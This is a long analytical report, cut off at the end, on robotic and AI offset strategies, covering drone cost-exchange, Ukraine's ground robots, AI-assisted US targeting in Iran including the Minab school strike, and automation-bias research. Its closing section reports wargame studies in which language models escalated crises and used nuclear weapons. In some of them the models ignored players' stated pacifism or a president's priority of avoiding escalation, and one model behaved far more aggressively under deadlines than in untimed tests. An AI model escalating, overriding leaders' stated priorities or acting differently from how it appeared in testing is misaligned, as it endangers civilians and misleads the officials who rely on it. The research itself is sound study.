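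Small interceptor drones, which sell for a few thousand dollars, reverse the result. The average cost of stopping one attacking drone is the interceptor's price divided by its chance of a hit, so a $3,000 interceptor that hits one time in three costs $9,000 per success, about a quarter of the Shahed's $35,000 price. If the defence stops 90 percent of the drones, the attacker spends $350,000 for each one that gets through.

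Who gains also depends on what each weapon protects and how much money each side has. A $4 million missile is well spent if it saves a $100 million radar and nothing cheaper can do the job. A state with a tenth of its enemy's money must make the enemy spend more than ten dollars for each of its own to outlast it. Kallenborn expects cheap autonomous weapons to favour the defence, because a defender knows the ground and can use simpler machines that hardly need to move. That would help an outnumbered state hold its own territory more than it would help it take territory from a stronger neighbour.

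### What a robotic offset requires

The first requirement is production at scale, because cheap machines don't last long. *Offset-X* (Lynch, Lee et al., 2023) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the drones used in combat in Ukraine in the first months of the 2022 invasion were lost, mostly to electronic countermeasures. Quadcopters survived three flights on average. At that rate, an army flying 1,000 quadcopters once a day each would have to replace about 333 a day, or 10,000 a month. A state that lacks soldiers can do this if it has money and factories, but it cannot win by numbers of machines if its enemy has stronger industry, since the enemy can build them too.

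Robotic forces need communications that survive jamming. Drones can change frequency, relay messages through one another or, as some do in Ukraine, trail an optical fibre. Each method adds weight, cost or complexity, which makes it harder to keep the drones small and cheap.

Robotic forces need autonomy to keep operating when communications fail. Work argues in *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy* that machines may make mistakes, provided they decide faster than people and no worse. He expects such machines to help forces keep fighting when communications are patchy. But copies of one model tend to share their errors, so a thousand drones may all mistake tractors for tanks at once, and an enemy that discovers the weakness can exploit it until somebody fixes it.

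An armed force must also be able to reorganise around its new machines, which is often harder than buying them. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies what he calls adoption-capacity theory. According to this theory, how fast a military innovation spreads and who gains from it depend on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Technology with civilian uses and low unit costs spreads quickly, while an innovation that changes what a force sees as its main job or threatens the standing of its senior officers spreads slowly.

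The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was committed to battleships, so it used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy this and failed. Horowitz sees resistance like the British navy's in the US military's decision not to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Project Maven, which uses software to sort drone video, met less resistance because it didn't threaten pilots' careers.

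This theory is encouraging for a weaker state, because an enemy can buy the same drones within months but may need years to promote drone officers over tank officers, rewrite its training and let junior crews choose targets. However, predicting which side will change faster is difficult. Horowitz admits that arguments about military culture can become circular, since it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

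Software must also change quickly, since each side keeps finding ways to defeat the other's machines. Armenia suffered for failing to do this in its 2020 war with Azerbaijan over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh, when its older radars lacked up-to-date protection against jamming. Adapting faster is more likely to be decisive between forces that are otherwise closely matched. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) claims more broadly that a force able to adapt overnight "will crush" one that takes years to buy anything new. That is too strong, because a quick update does little for an army that has run out of shells, and a faulty one can ground a whole fleet.

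Finally, the lead has to last long enough to use. If a state needs 18 months to equip its brigades with a new kind of drone and its enemy can copy the design in 12, the state never has much of a lead. According to Work, the United States had a near monopoly on networks of guided weapons from the end of the Cold War until rivals began to catch up in the 2010s. The Pentagon paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets, but commercial firms developed nearly all of the third's, according to CNA, an American research organisation. Rivals can buy, copy or hire from the same industry. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) doubted for similar reasons that autonomy and AI would give the United States a lasting advantage. Work accepts that a lead may be short and wants the Pentagon to always be planning "the offset after next".

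Horowitz allows that the first states to have the most useful military AI could stay ahead for years if it turns out to differ greatly from commercial AI, or if training it needs more computing power than most countries can afford. But the finished software costs much less to run than to train, so it could still spread quickly if someone stole it or an ally shared it.

### The case against a drone revolution

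In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones did not favour the attacker, help the weaker side or put an end to close combat. They were testing a conclusion that many commentators drew from the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, that drones had made armies like Armenia's obsolete.

Nagorno-Karabakh is the most useful case here because robotic forces helped the stronger side. Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on defence in 2020 as Armenia did, and Turkey gave it drones, electronic warfare units and skilled operators. Azerbaijan also converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them as bait. Armenian radars revealed their positions when they switched on to track the biplanes, and Azerbaijan destroyed the radars with missiles and with loitering munitions, which circle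 until they find a target. Its larger drones could then attack almost freely. More advanced Russian jammers and air defences later made the drones less effective, but they arrived too late and in too small numbers to change the outcome.

Drones played little part in the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, climbed the cliffs and surprised some 2,000 Armenian troops. Fog kept the drones away, and the attackers relied on portable anti-tank weapons and artillery. Under the square law, a force outnumbered five to one would need units 25 times as effective to match its enemy. The law's assumptions did not hold in a surprise attack and street fighting, and the smaller force won without robots to offset its numbers.

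Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones can add a great deal to a capable force. They also find that drones need skilled people and other weapons to support them, and cannot by themselves make up for weaker conventional forces. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had earlier argued in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones were unlikely to be "winning weapons" between states, because air defences can shoot them down.

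The main weakness of the 2022 study is that it covers only large drones that fly at medium altitude, weigh more than 600 kilograms and number in the dozens. Calcara and colleagues say their findings apply only to the generation they studied. Air defences that can stop twenty such aircraft may not cope with thousands of small ones, the kind of force Becker had in mind. Lyons and colleagues, writing after three more years of war in Ukraine, call drones and the industry behind them the most important weapon on the battlefield. Their evidence includes many visits to the front, but they also set out to persuade Washington to spend more on the technology.

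The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who argues that drones have proved strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they cannot take ground, hold it or protect the people on it. This objection applies more to attackers than to defenders. An outnumbered defender may need only to stop the enemy from crossing a field, which drones can do without occupying it. *The drone revolution?* criticises the debate for sorting people into believers and sceptics with little room in between, and notes that most studies of drones' effectiveness concern American interventions. Those wars provide little evidence of how drones perform when both sides have air defences and jammers.

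Many of the disagreements shrink once the claim is specific. Calcara and colleagues make a good case that a weaker state cannot expect to beat a stronger one by buying a few dozen large drones. They do not rule out that mass-produced small drones, with good operators and artillery, could help a smaller army hold its lines.

### A great power's plan and a middle power's

*Offset-X* and its 2025 successor come from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Robert Work is on its board. The 2023 plan focuses on China. Its objectives include making war costlier for China and cheaper for the United States, leaving Chinese commanders less sure of victory, and shifting risk from people to machines and from expensive machines to cheap ones. It also calls for American forces that can fight their way into heavily defended regions.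 The 2025 version adds a concept based on sensors, AI and autonomy, and recommends spending at least 1 percent of the defence budget on innovation. It also recommends that the Pentagon focus less on stockpiles and more on production, with spare factory capacity that can expand quickly in a war.

The plan has two difficulties that its supporters have not resolved. First, Lyons and colleagues describe modern war as largely favouring the defender. That should help Taiwan hold its beaches, but American ships and aircraft coming to its aid would have to cross an area that Chinese missiles and drones defend. Second, China makes most of the world's commercial drones, so a contest in cheap machines may suit it better than the United States. Offset-X relies on better software and faster adaptation to compensate, but China's armed forces are also working on AI and swarms.

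In *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy*, Wyatt and Galliott (2021) argue that Australia, a middle power, should not copy the American plan. A great power uses an offset to keep or win dominance, whereas a middle power wants to deter larger or wealthier states and keep its place in the region. Australia has long relied on a lead in knowledge over its neighbours to make up for its small force. Robots could extend that lead without requiring many more soldiers.

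Australia's budget limits this ambition. Wyatt and Galliott calculate that the US Department of Defense's 2019 budget for uncrewed and autonomous systems was about 446 times what the Australian government invested in AI that year. The comparison is loose because it sets a broad category of military equipment against a narrower one, but the gap is clearly huge. Wyatt and Galliott therefore suggest that Australia act as a fast follower, waiting for another state to show that an innovation works and then adopting it before its neighbours do.

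To judge whether Australia can manage this, they extend Horowitz's theory to five variables:

- the threats the country faces
- its resources, including its arms industry and its access to foreign weapons
- its armed forces' capacity to change, which depends on how narrowly they define their main task, how much they experiment and how old they are as an organisation
- the public's willingness to accept autonomous weapons
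- the ability to develop or copy a way of fighting that suits the machines

They conclude that the Australian Army could build such an offset over the medium term if the government invests more in selected parts of the arms industry and defence officials become more willing to take risks. The opportunity is temporary, because autonomous machines are cheap enough for Australia's neighbours to afford them too.

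A fast follower also depends on someone else to go first and share or sell the results. Wyatt and Galliott list alliances among the other ways a state can respond to a rival's innovation, and note that a state can pursue several at once. Azerbaijan bought drones from Israel and Turkey, and Turkey also supplied much of the expertise. Many smaller states may therefore depend on trade and diplomacy to field a robotic offset.

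## What have the wars in Ukraine and Iran shown?

Two wars in 2026 have tested these conditions. Ukraine's army, which is smaller than Russia's, has used ground robots to supply its front line and, much less often, to attack. Iran responded to American and Israeli bombing with cheap drones and missiles, while the United States used AI to help choose targets. Most of the figures come from the governments and units doing the fighting, which have reasons to exaggerate. Outside investigators have looked closely at one event, the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

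### Robots on the supply run

Ukraine's ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports 31,769 missions in November, or about one every 80 seconds, and 203,019 in the first eleven months of the year. The monthly count rose by 26 percent from July to August but by only 1 percent from October to November. Mud, a shortage of robots or a lack of trained pilots could each explain the slowdown, but one month of data is too little to tell.

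Ukrainian units log each successful ground-drone mission in Delta, the army's battle map, and earn points to spend on equipment (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Specialists from Brave1, the state body that runs the equipment market, check the entries, which should catch invented missions. But the totals leave out drones that never arrived, and some of the growth may also come from units that used to run these missions without recording them.

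Russian drones have made it too dangerous for people to deliver supplies or collect the wounded near the front. Pilots steer first-person view (FPV) drones through an onboard camera, and there are now so many in the area that ordinary vehicles can no longer do either job. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies reach this zone. Trucks bring ammunition, water and batteries to depots in the rear. Crews move the loads to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally soldiers carry them on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. A robot can take over the last and most dangerous stage, and some models carry 200 to 300 kilograms.

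The ministry's total covers only supply and evacuation, so it doesn't show how often robots are used in combat. The best indication comes from the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of its robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The robots' monthly deliveries grew from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. At 300 kilograms a load, 300 tons takes about 1,000 trips, compared with 10,000 for soldiers carrying 30 kilograms each.

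Mines, drones and rough ground destroy many of the robots. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. The army lost six robots trying to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre journey. Bidochko argues that the lost robots should be compared with the rescue teams who would otherwise have crossed the same ground. By that measure the loss was small, although the mission would count as a defeat if judged only by the machines lost on each side.

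### Mostly remote control

People still operate most of these machines remotely. The ministry's totals do not separate piloted missions from autonomous ones, but UNITED24 Media describes the robots as remotely operated. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of Black Sea coast. An operator remotely controlled the robot's machine gun, which had AI-assisted aiming.

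The main claim of greater autonomy concerns robots that heavy drones drop behind Russian lines. The Third Army Corps first used this tactic in September, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* (2026). *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, says the drones can drop robots more than 10 kilometres behind the lines, and the robots then move towards their targets autonomously. The article doesn't explain how much of the route the software handles. Software has a clearer role in the air. UNITED24 Media reports that an AI-powered interceptor has brought down one of Russia's new jet-powered attack drones.

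The 203,019 missions are therefore strong evidence that cheap machines are useful, but weak evidence that AI is. Autonomy would help ground robots because hills and plants block radio signals near the ground, making the robots harder to control than aerial drones and easier to jam. 24 Канал calls jamming the main obstacle to larger robot attacks, and regards optical fibre or more onboard AI as essential.

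### The assault by 28 robots

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had attacked near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, with 28 armed ground robots and no infantry. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, eighteen carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate in Russian positions.

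The attack failed. Russian sources say Russian forces stopped the robots with many FPV drones and munitions dropped from the air. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won. The number 28 also comes from the Russian side, which had a reason to make the attack sound large and its defence impressive.

The robots' reported weapons may explain why they lost. Grenade launchers can hit trenches and vehicles but are nearly useless against a small drone overhead. In Lanchester's model, a unit that cannot harm its attacker adds no strength to its side and gives the enemy another target, so sending 56 robots might only have kept the Russian pilots busy for longer. Ground robots are also slow. One that rescued a casualty near Pokrovsk in March took 12 hours to travel about 24 kilometres. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has published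 a video of a robot knocking down an FPV drone by drifting into it, but an army can hardly rely on such collisions for defence.

Smaller attacks have gone better. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes one north of Dobropillya, in which operators of three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. In May the 100th Mechanized Brigade attacked with three robots, one of which distracted the defenders while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter. Both attacks had narrow aims, and the Russian squad did not know anyone had seen it.

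Axe expects the next 28 robots to have a better chance, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of them. More robots would help if they also had protection from drones, such as interceptors, jammers or guns that can shoot upwards. 24 Канал sees the attack as a different kind of success, because no Ukrainian soldier died in it. That is a gain, but the corps did not take the Russian positions it wanted.

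### Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

*‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian front-line units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength in February 2026, and some had 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. About 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000.

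Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, the Third Army Corps' unit for armed ground robots, makes the boldest claim about how much robots have eased this shortage. He says that in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive near Lyman in September and October, robots took over up to 80 percent of supply work and 90 percent of evacuations, in effect replacing about 6,000 infantry. Nobody outside the corps appears to have checked this. Even if he is right, 6,000 is only 2 percent of the national shortfall. The corps' commander, Andriy Biletsky, told Reuters that he planned to replace about a third of his front-line soldiers with robots by the end of the year, according to InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026). This is one corps' goal and not a target for the whole army, as Meanwhile in Ukraine points out.

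Robots also need people to drive, repair and load them. The army still gains, because this work is safer and less physically demanding. The average front-line soldier is in his mid-forties, and a man who can no longer march 25 kilometres with a pack may still be a good robot pilot. But soldiers are still needed to search cellars, guard prisoners and hold trenches overnight. Trenches, debris and buildings can stop a robot entirely.

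The war has gone better for Ukraine in 2026 than many expected. The Third Army Corps said in June that it had stabilised a 150-kilometre front (Zakharchenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Third Army Corps Says It Halted Russian Advances*), and 24 Канал credits Operation Vivaldi with retaking more than 176 square kilometres. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put the gains from the year's offensives at over 800 square kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground*. That is less than 1 percent of the Ukrainian territory Russia occupies.

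It is impossible to say how much of this the ground robots achieved, because no similar army fought the same battles without them. Aerial drones, minefields and artillery were also holding the front, and one of the offensives included a 15-kilometre advance underground. The safest conclusion is that ground robots let a very thin line of soldiers stay supplied, which also kept other weapons in action.

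### How Russia has responded

Russia uses ground robots for some of the same work. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, and that these losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. However, Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022 as of 23 November. The larger figure may include robots that were damaged but not destroyed. On either count, Russia has fielded thousands of these robots, so Ukraine is not the only side using them on a large scale.

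Russia has countered Ukraine's ground robots most effectively with aerial drones. Its FPV drones first drove Ukrainian vehicles off the supply routes, which created the need for ground robots, and then defeated the largest known robot assault. Russia also sends small squads through gaps in Ukraine's thinly held line. Robots are meant to relieve the shortage of soldiers that leaves these gaps, but supply robots don't detect soldiers hiding in buildings.

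InternetUA reports that the number of Ukrainian units using ground robots grew from 117 to 230 between January and May, and that the ministry approved 50 new Ukrainian models in the first part of 2026, compared with 60 in all of 2025. But Ukraine's advantage may lie more in how its units are organised than in the robots themselves. Officers in the Third Army Corps say they have cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent. If Horowitz's theory is right, Russia will find these changes harder to copy than the robots.

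### The American campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, about 6,000 in 13 days and over 11,000 in 29 days. The pace was about 420 targets a day from day 2 to day 13, and about 310 a day after that. A fast start is normal when planners have had years to prepare a target list. Later, they must find targets that move or that nobody has listed yet, and AI should matter most for that work.

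The main AI system was Maven, the targeting platform that gathers intelligence and suggests weapons. Maven still included Anthropic's model Claude because the war began the day after the Pentagon's deadline in its dispute with the company. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

Nobody has published how many of the 11,000 targets came from AI, or how many the planners would have found without it. Exercises before the war suggested that Maven greatly reduces the staff needed for targeting. But the pace of a bombing campaign also depends on aircraft, bombs and how well the enemy can shoot back, and Iran could do little to stop the attacks. The campaign shows that AI-assisted targeting can keep up with a very large air force, but not how much the software sped up the bombing.

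### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

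Most accounts give outdated information as the cause. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which called for reform, noted that a preliminary American military inquiry had found within two weeks that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. Military records still described the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, and an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

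People may also have ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence went unheeded for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's software for developing targets contained such alerts. If the sources are right, people trusted an old record and overrode the alerts to recheck it, so this was not simply a case of trusting a machine too much.

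The UN mission went further than the American inquiry is known to have. In September it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strikes on the school and on a sports centre in Lamerd, which together killed at least 178 civilians, were war crimes. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

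A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. More than 120 days later, the government had neither accepted blame nor released its findings, which were still unpublished on 23 October.

AI's role in the Iran school strike is officially unresolved. According to The New York Times, American investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but the public has not seen their answer. David Petraeus, a retired general giving his own assessment rather than the inquiry's, said in October that AI had helped with targeting and that he believed a person had made the final decision. In Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), a Ukrainian drone developer called the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

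A person's final approval offers little protection if they see only a wrong label and have no time to check it. But at Minab there could have been time. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare one target with recent satellite pictures, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one working day for 63 people. That is little work for attackers who choose when the war starts. The same check is harder in the third week, when new targets arrive every few minutes, so the error on the first day is less excusable than a later one would have been.

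US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and begun to use AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could work well, because a model that detects a playground in new images adds evidence missing from the old record. But it would also produce more alerts, and commanders who ignored the earlier ones might ignore these too.

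### The Strait of Hormuz

The New York Times reported that President Trump made destroying Iran's navy a top priority, to prevent Iran from interfering with world trade. Iran still kept most commercial ships out of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed before the war. It could do this without a navy because its drones and missiles on shore could reach the ships, and shipowners and insurers only had to believe that Iran might use them. A large tanker carries about 2 million barrels of oil, worth $160 million at $80 a barrel, and few owners will risk losing that cargo to a drone that costs about $35,000.

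In early April, a ceasefire that Pakistan helped to arrange halted the American bombing. Iran had not surrendered, and the Islamic Republic was still in power. The United States could hit hundreds of targets a day, but it could not make insurers cover tankers by bombing. Control of the strait became one of the main issues in the talks that followed.

Reopening the strait is a real example of the kind of problem an AI-powered state would exist to solve. It required naval escorts, guarantees for cargoes, agreement among allies and an offer Iran could accept. Maven speeds up only the military part of this work. Better coordination might have helped, but Iran still would not have given up its best source of leverage without getting something in return.

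### Iran's own offset

Iran could not protect its territory from the bombing, so it attacked targets that its enemies had to defend. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, including their data centres. A Patriot missile costs far more than the kind of drone Iran fired.

Supply can matter more than price. In the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American forces fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, according to press reports at the time. These made up about a quarter of the American stock and, at roughly $13 million each, cost between $1.3 billion and $2 billion. The American bombing campaign of 2026 lasted more than three times as long. At the rate of June 2025, a war of that length would use up about four fifths of the stock, and factories would need years to replace it. A commander worried about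 a second war, for example over Taiwan, also has to consider how many interceptors would be left for it.

This does not mean Iran won the exchange. Defenders can also stop slow drones with guns, aircraft or cheap interceptor drones. Ballistic missiles are harder to stop, but they cost Iran much more than drones. Harming others also did not protect Iran from damage. Its offset worked best at sea, where a few hits, or the fear of them, could keep hundreds of ships away.

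Iran also needed very little AI. A Shahed drone usually flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch. It can do this without a pilot or radio link, so the defender has less to jam. It suits fixed targets such as refineries and airfields, but is unlikely to hit a truck that has moved since the crew entered the coordinates.

### Which conditions were met

Ukraine and Iran each met some of the conditions for a robotic offset, for different reasons.

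| Condition | Ukraine's ground robots | Iran's drones and missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **Production at scale** | Met for supply work; armed robots are still few | Met, from stocks built up before the war |
| **Communications that survive jamming** | Partly met; the main limit on larger attacks | Hardly needed against fixed targets |
| **Autonomy** | Little used | Little needed against fixed targets |
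| **Reorganised forces** | Met in many units | Met; Iran has long relied on missiles in place of a modern air force |
| **Fast adaptation** | Met, but Russia adapts too | Little public evidence |
| **A lasting lead** | Not shown | Not shown; defenders are buying cheaper interceptors |

In both wars the weaker side did better at denying its enemy something than at taking anything itself. Ukraine kept its positions supplied under constant attack, and Iran kept ships out of a strait. This fits Kallenborn's expectation that cheap machines favour the defence, but it falls short of offsetting an enemy's whole advantage in numbers or wealth. The most advanced AI in either war probably belonged to the United States, which was already the much stronger side.

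Neither war shows much about how a war between major nuclear powers would go. Russia and the United States each fought a state without nuclear weapons, so neither had to fear that a setback at the front would lead to the destruction of its own cities. Ukraine's units communicate through Starlink satellites, which Russia has not destroyed. In a war with each other, China and the United States would each have strong reasons to attack the other's satellites early, and remotely piloted robots might then stop working in the first days.

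An error would also have different consequences in a war between nuclear powers. The mislabelled building in Minab was a school, and Iran could not respond with a nuclear strike. In a war between nuclear powers, an equally old record might list a command post for nuclear missiles as an ordinary barracks. If the attacker struck it, thinking it was hitting only soldiers, the other side might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

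## Would AI advisers and robotic forces make leaders readier to use force?

The strike on the school in Minab happened in a war that leaders had already decided to fight. AI could also affect the decision to go to war. An AI adviser can change what a leader believes about a war, such as the chance of winning it. Robotic forces can make a war easier for the leader to wage, because fewer soldiers die and fewer people have to agree to fight.

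Suppose a president values victory at 100 points, expects losses worth 50 points from the war and puts the chance of winning at 40 percent. The expected gain is 40 points, less than the expected losses, so the president keeps the peace. War would look worthwhile if an AI adviser raised the president's estimate of the chance of winning to 60 percent, or if that estimate stayed at 40 percent but robots cut the expected losses to 30 points.

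AI advice can also make leaders less ready to use force. National security officials tend to be overconfident, so an adviser with more accurate forecasts might often talk a leader out of a war.

### How people use a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

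Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot air defence missiles, together with a habit of relying on the automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people, according to Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that, write Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

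Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was right.

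People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, changing their answers after AI advice 25 percent of the time. The figure was about 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

The experiment is better evidence of who takes AI's advice than of who trusts it too much, because the curve counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 pictures right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

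Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original study. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the AI had finished its testing. Military training may explain these differences, but the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

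Both groups kept their own answer in about 45 percent of the easier rounds even though the AI's advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the 45 percent figure probably exaggerates the aversion, because it seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to change. The number of rounds used to calculate it almost exactly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

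A president deciding on war has more time and more people to consult than these participants, but has no picture to check against an AI's prediction that a neighbour will surrender within a week. Better AI may also make the problem worse. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a leader whose AI adviser has been right for two years may stop questioning the basis for its advice.

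Whether automation bias makes war more likely depends on which option the AI tends to recommend, since a leader could accept bad advice to stay at peace as easily as bad advice to fight.

### Crisis games between language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. They ran ten games per model in each of three scenarios, 150 in all.

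All five models escalated early, even when the game began without a conflict, and they tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, but about 7 percent of those of GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without further training. One of GPT-4-Base's reasons was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, but the large gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base is still relevant, because a government that builds its own military model also decides how to train it.

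*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts responded to an imaginary crisis in which Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, with 80 games for each setup. There were 21 possible actions over two moves. Between the moves, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

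GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models behaved less like the experts. Some of the models' choices were more cautious than the experts', such as ordering the fleet more often to hold fire unless fired upon. The experts often turned aggressive too. Of the human teams that began with de-escalation, 65 percent did so on the second move, compared with 73 to 86 percent of the simulated teams.

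More worryingly, the models may not advise restraint even when a leader asks for it. When Lamparth and colleagues described every player on some simulated teams as a strict pacifist and every player on others as an aggressive sociopath, the teams' actions did not differ significantly. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

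*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two of them, or two copies of one, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player was told it was an accident.

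In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed off only 25 percent of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

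Deadlines changed the results most. The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost when there was no deadline, but it used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Even so, a defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

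### What a game can show about an adviser

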